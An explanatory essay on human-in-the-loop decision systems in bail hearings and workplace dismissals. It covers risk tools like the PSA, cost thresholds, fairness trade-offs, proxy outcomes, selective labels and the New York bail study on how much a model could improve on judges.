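# Human-in-the-Loop Decisions: Dividing Authority Between Officials, Employers and Machine Learning Models

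## What is a human-in-the-loop decision system?

In a human-in-the-loop decision system, a model produces a score or recommendation about a person, and a human makes or confirms the decision. American judges use such systems when they decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and again at sentencing and parole. Employers use them to decide whom to hire, discipline and dismiss. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) attributes their popularity to a desire to keep a human decision maker while gaining the precision and efficiency of an algorithm. Whether a system achieves either goal depends on who controls each step.

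### A bail hearing, step by step

A bail hearing, or first appearance hearing, takes place shortly after an arrest, before any court has found the person guilty. The judge decides whether to release the arrestee until the case ends and, if so, on what conditions. Imai and colleagues studied these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the model was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US pretrial risk tool that uses nine factors to score arrestees.

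Employees of the clerk's office first search online systems for the arrestee's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. The tool does not use race or gender. A published table assigns points to each factor, giving more points to factors that were more strongly linked to the outcome in past cases. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool, explains the arithmetic. Four factors feed the score for failure to appear in court, seven feed the score for a new arrest, and five feed a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The first two totals are converted to scales from 1 to 6, where 1 is the most favorable score.

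The result is a risk score, an estimate of how likely an outcome is among people with the same recorded traits. Two arrestees with identical records get the same score, even if they differ in ways that weren't recorded.

A score of 4 does not specify conditions of release, so local policy supplies a grid that pairs scores with conditions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) used a sample report in a survey on judges' decisions. The report's grid ranges from no conditions, through one phone contact a month with court reminders, to a monthly face-to-face meeting with criminal history checks. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells jurisdictions never to include detention or financial conditions in the grid, but the Dane County framework, in use from 2017, recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

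In Dane County, the judge made the final decision and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defense attorney sometimes described the arrestee's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or criminal history.

Bail hearings can take only minutes. *Some Observations*, by Stemen and Griffin, reports that hearings in four Illinois counties typically lasted four to six minutes before a 2023 reform of the state's bail law. After the reform, hearings in which prosecutors sought detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) describes sessions in Harris County, Texas, in which up to 45 arrestees appeared by video for a minute or two each, almost never with a lawyer. In four Utah counties, judges made the first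 decision without a hearing (*Triage Score*, 2026). They ruled on a paper file, with no statement from the defendant or anyone else, so they had little information that a model could not also have.

When a judge sets money bail, whether the defendant goes home depends on whether they can pay. *Pretrial Detention and Bail* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2017) reports that in Philadelphia between 2008 and 2013, 40% of defendants with bail set at $500 stayed in jail.

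The last stage is review, which is often limited. In Harris County, a judge looked at each bail amount one business day later and changed fewer than 1% of those in misdemeanor cases. Smith notes that in federal courts, parties rarely appeal detention rulings and judges usually write no decision. Before the Illinois reform, judges in the four counties gave no reasons for 49% to 88% of their bond decisions. Without reasons on the record, a reviewer cannot tell whether the first judge weighed the score, followed it by habit or never looked at it.

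### The same steps in a dismissal

Amazon's warehouses are an example from employment. The system records how fast each worker processes orders and how long the worker pauses between tasks, which the company calls "time off task". The worker's rate is the score, and management sets the target. When the rate falls below the target, the system produces a warning or a termination.

Who decides at that point is in dispute. Digital Trends quotes a letter from a lawyer for Amazon describing a system that "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that any automatic system terminates employees and, according to Business Insider, said that a supervisor can override the system. Both accounts can be true if a termination goes ahead unless a supervisor intervenes, in which case the supervisor's authority is limited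 to stopping a process the system has already started. The Week's *Amazon's productivity monitoring system is reportedly making employees feel like robots* reports that more than 300 workers at one facility lost their jobs between 2017 and 2018 after missing quotas. Business Insider and The Week both draw on reporting by The Verge, so they do not corroborate each other.

To appeal a decision, a worker needs to know that a system was involved and what data it used. California's governor approved a law on this, SB 947, on September 30, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. According to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final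 hours* (2026), if the system was the primary evaluator, a human must review and corroborate the decision, and the worker may request the data behind it.

### Prediction and decision

Both cases mix the question of what will happen with the question of what to do about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal risk assessment, separate the two with a small set of symbols. They devised the symbols for courts, but they also apply to the workplace.

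| Symbol | Meaning | Bail hearing | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Recorded traits | Age, pending charges, missed court dates | Work rate, time off task |
| U | Relevant facts outside the record | A relative who promises to drive the defendant to court | A faulty scanner that slowed the worker |
| ε | Noise: cues with little or no bearing on the outcome | The defendant's demeanor, the judge's fatigue | A supervisor's bad mood |
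| Y | Outcome | Missed court date, new arrest | Future performance |
| D | Decision | Release, bail or detention | Keep, warn, retrain or dismiss |

The machine's prediction is Ŷ_M = f(X), and the human's is Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the rules, explicit or intuitive, that turn information into a forecast. The human benefits from the private information U but is handicapped by ε. Whether the benefit outweighs the handicap is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from judge to judge. The model applies f identically every time, even when the missing U would have changed the prediction.

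Neither prediction determines D. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, yet one may release the defendant and the other may set bail. They disagree about how much risk justifies jail, which is a value judgment. The law can also change which prediction is relevant. Imai and colleagues describe New York's statute as directing judges to consider the risk of missed court dates, while Arizona and Iowa have judges weigh both that risk and the risk of new crime.

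Prediction and decision also depend on each other. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* points out that current tools estimate the risk of misconduct if the court releases a person without support. A text-message reminder might lower that risk, so a high score can be as much a reason to send a reminder as to jail the person. A person in jail also cannot miss a court date, so the data never include Y for anyone the judge jails. This gap, known as selective labels, makes it harder to check whether the judge or the model was right.

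A productivity rate measures past work, but an employer who dismisses a worker for a low rate usually assumes that it will stay low. The employer may never state or test that prediction.

### Who holds authority

Four parties share control of a bail decision. The first sets the rules. Legislatures and higher courts write the legal standard, and a local policy team translates it into the grid of conditions. New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment PSA Information Page* (2022) lists law enforcement, prosecutors, defense counsel, judicial officers and corrections among the members of such a team. The second party is the developer. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed the PSA, and APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports that it is based on data from roughly 750,000 cases in about 300 jurisdictions. The third is the judge, with whom the final decision "always lies", according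 to APPR. The fourth is a reviewer, who comes after the judge. In a warehouse, the corresponding parties are the managers who set the quota, the engineers who build the metric, the supervisor, and whoever hears the worker's complaint.

The developer exercises authority by defining terms, which makes that authority easy to overlook. In the PSA, a "new criminal arrest" includes an arrest by citation or summons, and a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. Every judge who reads the score adopts these definitions, usually without discussing them.

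*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified system with two decision makers. A strategic decision maker chooses the algorithm to serve a social goal, and a practical decision maker reviews its recommendations and decides individual cases. In the paper's example, the strategic decision maker at an employment service wants to lower unemployment. The algorithm predicts each job seeker's chances of finding work and recommends support, such as a funded training course, and a caseworker approves or changes the recommendation.

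Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that if caseworkers face no constraints, the strategist who chooses the algorithm has no control over the values that the system realizes. Limiting overrides helps only partly. They prove that even when caseworkers may change no more than a fixed share of recommendations, a strategist who ignores those changes can pick the wrong algorithm. One remedy they offer is to choose the algorithm that does best under the worst behavior caseworkers could show. Even a caseworker with perfect forecasts will send the training money to the wrong people if they do not know that the strategist also wants to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications.

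These results show what can happen, but they do not show how often officials depart from policy or whether the departures do harm. An official who uses private information well may serve the strategist's goal better than the algorithm would.

### What counts as a model

The word "model" covers very different things. Most of the risk tools that courts use are actuarial formulas, short weighted checklists that a clerk could complete by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's weights appear to be rounded to whole numbers from the results of a logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome). COMPAS, a commercial tool whose vendor discloses little about how it works, seems to approximate a similar additive formula.

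Machine learning software instead fits many versions of the prediction function f to past data and keeps the one with the smallest error, so it can capture patterns that no analyst specified in advance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such system in use for criminal risk assessment, a Pennsylvania parole board system that combines many decision trees. They suggest that such models may have spread slowly because they are opaque. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than the older formulas. This may be because courts record only a few traits per person, while machine learning gains most from rich data such as text, audio or video.

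Employers have richer data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 947* (2026) describes automated decision systems as typically predictive AI that finds hidden patterns in enormous datasets and reduces them to a score, classification or recommendation. Some hiring tools now use language models, which can take the whole text of a résumé as X. A defendant's lawyer who wants to contest a PSA score can recompute it from the published table in a few minutes, but a rejected applicant has no comparable way to check a language model's ranking.

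### Due process and degrees of delegation

Due process is the procedure owed before a person loses liberty, property or another protected interest. Its core elements are notice, a chance to answer, and a neutral decision maker. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require government to provide it. It applies to pretrial detention and to the dismissal of public employees whom the law protects from removal without cause. Private employees generally have to rely on a contract or on statutes like California's. For a risk score, notice and a chance to answer mean at least that the person learns of the score and can correct its inputs. APPR therefore advises courts to give individual PSA scores to the person charged and to both sides' lawyers.

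How much procedure a system needs depends partly on how much it decides. A model may only advise, as the PSA does in Dane County, where nothing happens until the judge acts. It may decide subject to review, so its output takes effect unless a human intervenes, which is the most natural reading of the Amazon accounts. It may also decide alone.

Kentucky has a working example of the last kind. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a program that the state phased in from 2013 to 2017. People arrested for certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, with a combined PSA score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12, were released without bail or a judge's decision. About 21% of cases qualified. Judges had previously released only 19.8% of such defendants on those terms, and the program raised the rate by about 50 percentage points. In Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release*,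 a Kentucky pretrial official says that staff run the assessment and release people "without contacting a judge". Everyone else still went before a judge, so the rule could release people but not detain them.

The formal category can mislead, however, because people with the power to decide may not use it. Harris County's hearing officers had full authority over bail, and the schedule of amounts based on the charged offense was only advisory. In 2015 they lowered the scheduled amount in 7.2% of cases, raised it in 10.7%, and left it unchanged in about four out of five. The federal court that heard the challenge to the county's system concluded that neither the hearing officers nor the judges who reviewed them were making individualized assessments. Laws that require meaningful human involvement are aimed at this kind of problem.

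## How are values turned into an objective a model can serve?

A model can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court, but people have to decide how bad a missed court date is compared with a week in jail. Before a model can help, they have to define its objective by specifying the outcome that matters, how bad each kind of error is, and the constraints on the decision.

### The choices that come before a model

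A model needs a definite outcome to predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that state law usually guides this choice for pretrial tools, which predict missed court dates, new arrests or both. Sentencing and parole tools usually predict some form of recidivism (a return to crime). Prediction covers less of what matters at sentencing than before trial, because sentencing judges also weigh remorse, personal culpability and the punishment the offense deserves. A recidivism score therefore leaves out part of the judge's objective, which also makes it harder to measure whether the model improves on the judge.

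The next choice is how much weight to give each kind of error. A false positive is a person the model flags who would have caused no harm, and a false negative is a person it doesn't flag who goes on to cause harm. At a bail hearing, a false positive can put a harmless person in jail, while a false negative can lead to the release of someone who then skips court or commits a crime. When an employer decides whether to dismiss a worker, the errors are firing someone who would have recovered and keeping someone who doesn't.

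Constraints rule out some decisions regardless of the trade-offs. California Courts (2024) describes a framework that leaves detention out of its grid of release conditions because statutes and court rules determine who is eligible for it. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* says that a jurisdiction may pair scores with the least restrictive conditions that help people succeed on release. An employer might likewise decide never to count a slow week after an injury toward dismissal.

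Someone must also decide which facts the model may use. Most criminal justice tools use the current charge, prior record and age, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, and some add gender, employment or length of residence. Leaving out a sensitive trait does not make a tool neutral about it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so age correlates with race. They also cite evidence that ignoring gender can overstate women's risk of reoffending. A rule against using gender may therefore lead a court to treat some women more harshly than their risk warrants.

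### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that misconduct by a released defendant costs m, that detention costs d, and that detention prevents the misconduct. Let p be the probability of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant. Release then has an expected cost of p × m. Detention costs d in every case, including those in which the defendant would have done nothing wrong. Detention is cheaper on average when

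p × m > d, or equivalently, p > d/m.

The ratio d/m is the threshold. In an example with a two-level score, every defendant has either a 10% or a 50% risk of misconduct.

| Cost of misconduct | Threshold (d/m) | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 12d | 8.3% | Detain | Detain |
| m = 4d | 25% | Release | Detain |
| m = 1.5d | 66.7% | Release | Release |

Three towns with these cost ratios could use the same score, and one could jail everyone, another only the high group, and the third no one, without any of them making a statistical mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

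The formula can also be used to infer the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A judge who detains defendants whose risk of misconduct is above 20% and releases those below it is acting as if misconduct were five times as bad as detention. The judge may never have thought about this ratio, and might reject it if someone pointed it out.

The threshold depends on what m and d include. A violent crime does far more harm than a missed court date, so a single threshold for both makes little sense. If a violent crime is 50 times as harmful as detention, the threshold for that risk falls to 2%. Besides the jail's daily budget, d should include the wages, jobs and homes that people in jail can lose. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, says research finds that pretrial detention harms detainees and can make future offending more likely. Any later crimes that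 detention causes also belong in d, and adding them raises the threshold.

The simple formula also omits every option except jail and doing nothing. Suppose a text-message reminder costs c and prevents a share s of missed court dates. The reminder is worth sending when p × s × m > c. If it costs a thousandth as much as detention and prevents a quarter of missed dates, then the town where m = 1.5d should send one to anyone with a risk above about 0.3%. That includes everyone in the town, even though it jails no one.

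In a dismissal, m is the cost of keeping a worker who continues to perform badly, and d is the cost of letting a worker go. Suppose replacing a worker costs a company a quarter as much as keeping a bad one. If the company counts only its own costs, it should dismiss anyone with more than a 25% chance of continued poor performance. Now suppose the worker's lost income is twice the replacement cost. Counting that loss as well triples d and raises the threshold to 75%, even though the prediction is the same.

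### A conflict between two kinds of fairness

Many people would also require the model to treat groups fairly. The same two-level score shows why this requirement is hard to write down. In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, with 250 high scores in group A and 500 in group B. The score is equally accurate in both groups, in that half of the people with high scores and a tenth of those with low scores would engage in misconduct if released. "Harmless" describes a person who would not engage in misconduct if released.

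| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, misconduct | 125 | 250 |
| High score, harmless | 125 | 250 |
| Low score, misconduct | 75 | 50 |
| Low score, harmless | 675 | 450 |
| Share of harmless people with a high score | 125 of 800 (15.6%) | 250 of 700 (35.7%) |
| Share of misconduct cases with a low score | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 50 of 300 (16.7%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but harmless members of group B are more than twice as likely to get one as harmless members of group A. The score also misses a larger share of the misconduct in group A. Both gaps arise because the groups have different base rates. In group A, 20% of members would engage in misconduct, compared with 30% in group B.

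A public dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, was about this difference. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its errors more often overstated Black defendants' risk and understated white defendants' risk. Critics of the report answered that the scores were well calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of recidivism for both groups. Both claims can be true of the same tool, as they are in the table.

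*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that the conflict is general. It defines three conditions. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that 50% of the people in each group who score 50% have the outcome. Balance for the negative class requires that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class requires the same for people with the outcome. ProPublica's criticism concerned the two balance conditions, and the reply concerned calibration.

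A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every case perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. In one group, let b be the base rate, x the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b).

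If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so b must be the same too. A perfect model is the exception, because x = 0 and y = 1 make the left side undefined. In the example, harmless people have an average score of 16.3% in group A and 24.3% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

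The result applies to any method of assigning risk, so a court cannot avoid it by relying on judges' estimates instead of the tool. A real tool may not meet even one of the conditions. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the PSA was miscalibrated by race in Kentucky. At some scores, white defendants had a higher crime rate than Black defendants with the same score, and at others a lower one.

Suppose a court wants harmless people in both groups to face the same 15.6% chance of detention. It could keep jailing all 250 high scorers in group A and jail only about 219 of the 500 in group B. Defendants in group A could then object that they always go to jail at a 50% risk, while most people in group B with the same risk go home. If the court jails every high scorer instead, harmless people in group B can object that they are wrongly detained far more often. Jailing no one would satisfy both groups,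 but it would allow the 375 cases of misconduct that detaining every high scorer would have prevented. The court can learn each option's consequences from the data, but not which objection should prevail.

The harm from a higher rate of false positives in one group also depends on what a high score leads to. It is small if the result is a text message and much more serious if the result is jail.

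Some researchers include fairness in the objective. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) treats it as one of two goals, alongside the decision maker's own, and studies the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. This exposes rules that are needlessly bad on both goals, but someone still has to choose a point on the frontier. Tschiatschek and colleagues write the choice as a sum, in which the person who selects the algorithm adds measures of social value to the main goal and gives each a weight, which makes the priorities explicit but does not justify them.

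*Fairness without Regret* (2019) notes that people often cannot justify one exact objective. In its example, an admissions rule for two places combines IQ and grades, with θ setting their relative weight. When θ is one half, the rule admits two men. When θ is between 1/4 and 3/8, it admits one man and one woman. If both weightings are equally reasonable, the institution can choose the balanced result without giving up a better-justified objective. This approach works only within the range of weights that people accept as reasonable, so they must still settle where that range ends. In the example, a θ below 1/4 would admit two women, but the accepted range excludes such values.

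### How the PSA divides the work

The PSA handles prediction and policy in separate steps. Its developers chose the three outcomes, the nine factors and the points for each factor. The points appear to be rounded odds ratios, which measure how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. Rounding loses some precision but produces a table that a clerk can use by hand.

The local grid of conditions, also called a Decision-Making Framework, turns the resulting scores into recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a fixed formula that combines the three scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. A judge in Dane County therefore received a forecast from national developers and a local policy on how to respond to it.

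A sample grid from the Bureau of Justice Assistance includes detention, unlike APPR's guidance and the California framework, but presumes it only for violent felony charges. The bureau describes such a grid as a statement of what the jurisdiction wants in the ordinary case.

Local teams also start from existing guidance. A jurisdiction that adopts APPR's guidance accepts its views about punishment and evidence along with a scoring table. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* starts from the legal presumption of release and aims to move courts away from jail and money bail. Its *Promoting Success* recommends conditions that research has shown to improve court appearance or lawful behavior, and notes that financial conditions have not been shown to work.

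A judge may find it hard to tell prediction from policy. The *PSA Scoring App* automates the tool, integrates the local grid and prepares a report for each person, so a judge could easily mistake the recommended conditions for a statistical finding. Ludwig and Mullainathan ask whether to show judges the underlying risk or only the recommendation. A judge who sees only "cash bail" cannot tell whether the defendant is just over the threshold or far above it, and so has less information when deciding whether to override the recommendation.

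### Values that enter through proxies and defaults

The people who write the framework at least know they are making policy. Other value judgments enter earlier, when developers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome they care about. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) examines how this happens in sentencing tools. A developer could define recidivism as a new conviction, a formal charge or any arrest. For people on probation, it could include a return to jail for a technical violation, such as missing a meeting, failing a drug test or failing to pay a court debt. Under that last definition, being poor may raise a person's score.

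Eaglin finds that most tools use arrest. Arrests are easy to count, but they depend on what the police do as well as on what the person does. If 300 people in each of the two groups of 1,000 would commit a crime if released, and the police arrest all 300 in group B but only 200 in group A, the arrest rates are 30% for group B and 20% for group A, as in the earlier table. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests would then understate the risk of crime in group A. Testing the score against arrest records could not reveal the error, because the same policing would distort both the predictions and the test.

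Even a narrow definition takes judgment. Eaglin describes the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which Canadian researchers built to predict new charges for violent offenses. The researchers counted assaults without physical contact as violent. Some of the people they studied were in institutions during the follow-up period, so they also counted incidents there that their assistants believed would have led to charges outside.

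Employers face the same problem when they use past ratings as a proxy for job performance. A rating records a supervisor's opinion. If supervisors have underrated older workers, a model trained on their ratings will predict low ratings for older workers, and it will look accurate when checked against new ratings from the same supervisors. In a warehouse, orders per hour is a more objective measure but a narrower one, since it omits the time a worker spends helping a colleague or checking a damaged package. Hiring models also have selective labels, as Ludwig and Mullainathan point out, because employers see job performance only for the people they hired.

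Developers' defaults also matter, including whose records they use. Eaglin reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission drew its data from four of the state's 67 counties. One of Ohio's tools is based on data from 681 adults on probation in a study that covered 14 of 88 counties. Eaglin argues that developers want data that is cheap and easy to get, which can lead them to make choices that conflict with a state's sentencing policy. A county outside the sample may have different police practices and services, but its residents' scores will still be based on data from the sampled counties.

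Part two of *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023) traces such defaults through the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used HART to help decide which arrested people could enter a rehabilitation program. Those who completed the program avoided prosecution and a criminal record. HART used 34 predictors to forecast offending over the next two years. It rated people high risk if it predicted a violent offense, moderate risk if it predicted any other offense, and low risk if it predicted none. Only people rated moderate risk were eligible for the program.

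Every part of that design affected who got into the program. A one-year window would have moved some people from moderate to low risk and out of the program, and a different definition of a serious offense would have moved others in. The developers also described the output as a forecast of "offender dangerousness", although the people it scored had been arrested but not convicted. An officer who reads that label may assume a person is guilty when they are still legally presumed innocent.

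### Do values and prediction separate cleanly?

The threshold formula suggests a division of labor in which statisticians estimate p and officials choose d/m. A legislature that changes its mind about the harm of detention can then move the threshold without rebuilding the model, and critics can dispute d/m without disputing the forecast. If an official instead adjusted the risk estimates to get the desired number of detentions, nobody could check either the forecast or the policy.

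However, the separation holds only after someone has defined the outcome. Ranking two defendants by probability of arrest can put them in the opposite order from ranking them by probability of violent crime. The developer has already chosen which outcome to predict by the time officials discuss the threshold.

The number of levels in a score also limits which values can affect the result. If a score has only two levels, with risks of 10% and 50%, every threshold between those figures produces the same decisions. A town that thinks misconduct is three times as bad as detention will jail the same people as one that thinks it is nine times as bad. The low group might be an even mix of people with 5% and 15% risks. A town with a 12% threshold would want to jail only those at 15%, but the score doesn't separate them. More levels reduce this problem, and the PSA's six levels are a compromise between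 detail and simplicity.

Decisions can also change the probability of the outcome being predicted. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that risk tools may help cause the recidivism they predict. For example, a high score might lead a judge to jail someone who then loses a job and later turns to crime. The new arrest would appear to confirm the score. The paper proposes that developers and users explain how a tool interacts with the institutions around it, as well as how it computes its output. How often scores are partly self-fulfilling in this way is an empirical question, and probably depends on whether high scores lead to jail or to help.

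The tool may also influence the values. In a later article, *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, Eaglin argues that sentencing technologies subtly change the concepts that shape punishment. A judge who sees a risk score in every file may come to regard risk as the main question at sentencing, even where the law gives equal weight to what the offender deserves. If so, officials choose their cost ratios with values that the tool has already influenced.

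These objections make the division less clean, but it is still useful. Once the outcome, population and set of levels are fixed, the forecast and the threshold are separate questions, and a court benefits from answering them separately. However, not everything on the developer's side is purely technical.

### Who may set the objective?

Developers who make value judgments need some authority to do so. In the first part of their paper, Yeung and Harkens compare criminal justice officials with engineers and doctors. Engineers and doctors make "safety-critical" decisions, and their authority comes mainly from expertise, whereas police officers and judges make "rights-critical" decisions with authority that comes from the public through law. A developer who decides what counts as dangerous is helping to exercise that public power, and technical skill alone does not authorize them to do so. Yeung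 and Harkens therefore regard such design choices as constitutional choices. They say data scientists tend to set aside legal context as irrelevant noise, a habit they call the "contextual detachment mindset".

They recommend that developers work closely with legal experts, starting with the decision whether to build a tool at all. An authority that cannot show that a tool complies with public law should not use it. This standard is demanding, and a defender of risk tools could reply that judges without them also apply thresholds that no legislature approved and that differ between courtrooms. A published threshold can at least be challenged. But a judge holds an office created by law, and a higher court can reverse the judge's decision. A vendor has no such legal standing when it chooses which outcome a tool predicts, and a court reviewing one bail decision will rarely reconsider how the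 vendor defined an arrest.

Eaglin argues that developers settle contested questions of sentencing policy in the absence of law. She calls for measures to make tools transparent, accessible and interpretable so that the communities that use them can influence their design. On her account, publishing a table of weights would not be enough, because most residents could not tell from it which policy choices the developers had made.

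In practice, local policy teams do much of this work. The Bureau of Justice Assistance says that the people with a stake in the system should reach consensus on a pretrial grid. APPR's *Release Conditions Matrix* adds community partners and asks participants to explore how they perceive, measure and mitigate risk. Such a team knows the local jail, court calendar and available services better than a legislature does. But its members may mostly be officials who work together every day, and their agreement is weak evidence that the public, or the people in jail, would accept the same cost ratio. Their authority is stronger when they apply a standard set by elected lawmakers than when they decide for themselves what justifies detention.

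According to *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), Kasy and Abebe object that many fairness tests check only whether a system treats people of equal merit alike, with merit defined by the decision maker's own objective. Such tests can reinforce existing inequality. For example, a warehouse that defines merit as orders per hour passes if it treats equally fast workers the same, even if the required pace drives out most workers over 50. Kasy and Abebe suggest examining how a system affects inequality and who has the power to choose its objective.

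A private employer has a stronger claim to choose its own goals than a vendor supplying software to a court, since running a business includes deciding what work to reward. But the employer isn't entitled to ignore the costs to others, and anti-discrimination law already limits its choices. Within those limits, workers usually have no vote on a quota they think is wrong, though they can bargain for a different one, try to persuade the company to change it, or ask lawmakers to intervene.

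## How much could a model improve on human decisions?

Once officials have chosen an objective, they can ask whether a model would achieve it better than a person does. The most detailed answer comes from bail hearings in New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions there with those a machine learning model would have recommended.

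### The New York bail study

The data covered 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 1, 2008 and November 1, 2013. Many never reached a bail decision, often because the police gave the person a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. In the part of the data used to build and test the model, judges released 73.6% of defendants. Of those released, 15.2% missed a court date, and the police rearrested 25.8% before their cases ended.

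New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the team trained the model to predict failure to appear. The fall in "crime" that the study reports in New York is therefore mainly a fall in missed court dates. The model's inputs were the current charge, the prior record and age. Judges had this information too, along with a recommendation from a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The study thus compares the model with judges who already had a simple tool.

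The model consisted of gradient boosted trees, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The team measured the model's error in each training case with the penalty

−[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)].

Here p is the predicted probability of a missed court date, and y is 1 if the defendant missed one and 0 otherwise. The penalty is larger for more confident mistakes. If a defendant comes to court, it is 0.9 for a forecast of 60% and 2.3 for a forecast of 90%.

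A complex model can fit chance patterns in past cases and then fail on new ones. To guard against this, the team trained the model on 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others. The team also set aside 203,338 cases for the final version of the paper, so that repeated adjustments could not tailor the model to the final test.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. A belief that jail is very harmful could by itself explain that figure, but not why judges also jailed people with much lower predicted risks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the errors depended on the current charge, with judges tending to release high-risk people when the charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious.

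Comparing judges with one another revealed a similar problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that release rates were nearly 25 percentage points higher among the most lenient fifth of judges than among the strictest fifth. The stricter judges drew their extra detentions from the whole range of predicted risk, whereas if judges differed only in their thresholds for detention, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the next-riskiest defendants. Because the stricter judges didn't choose the next-riskiest defendants, their extra detentions improved safety less than they could have.

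### Selective labels

These comparisons are difficult because of selective labels, meaning that nobody knows whether the defendants in jail would have come to court. Released defendants with the same records may be a poor guide, because judges may have jailed the others for good reasons that the records omit. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge jails 20 of them after hearing that they tried to flee from the police. If 10% of the other 80 miss court, the rate among the 20 in jail would probably have been higher.

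The New York courts assigned cases almost at random among judges who sat in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants and had similar private information about them. Kleinberg and colleagues used 577 such groupings, which had at least five judges each and averaged 909 cases.

In a simplified example, two judges each see 100 comparable defendants. The model then picks 10 more people to jail from among those the more lenient judge released.

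| | Released | Jailed | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 85 | 15 | 14 |
| Strict judge | 75 | 25 | 11 |
| Lenient judge, with the model jailing 10 more | 75 | 25 | 8 |

The outcomes in the last row are on record because all 10 people were free. If 6 of them missed court, jailing all 10 would have prevented 6 missed dates, while the strict judge's extra detentions prevented only 3. The model does better at the same jailing rate, even if the judges had private information.

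The method cannot show what would happen if the model released any of the 15 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Because no such judge exists, they extend the trend among real ones. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 20%, 22% and 24% among those they release, a straight line suggests 26% for a judge who releases everyone. This estimate depends on the trend staying straight, but misconduct could rise steeply over the last 10% if judges save jail for people about whom they have unusually alarming private information.

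Methods for handling selective labels are still developing. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying the rules of thumb that evaluators now use and providing more efficient ways to estimate performance from selectively labeled data.

### The size of the potential gain

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and the court jails the riskiest first. According to the version of their paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018, this policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

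At the release and failure rates in the New York data, about 264 of every 1,000 defendants would be jailed and 112 would miss court. The first option would prevent about 28 of the missed court dates, and the second would send about 111 fewer people to jail. A court could choose a mixture of the two but could not get both gains in full.

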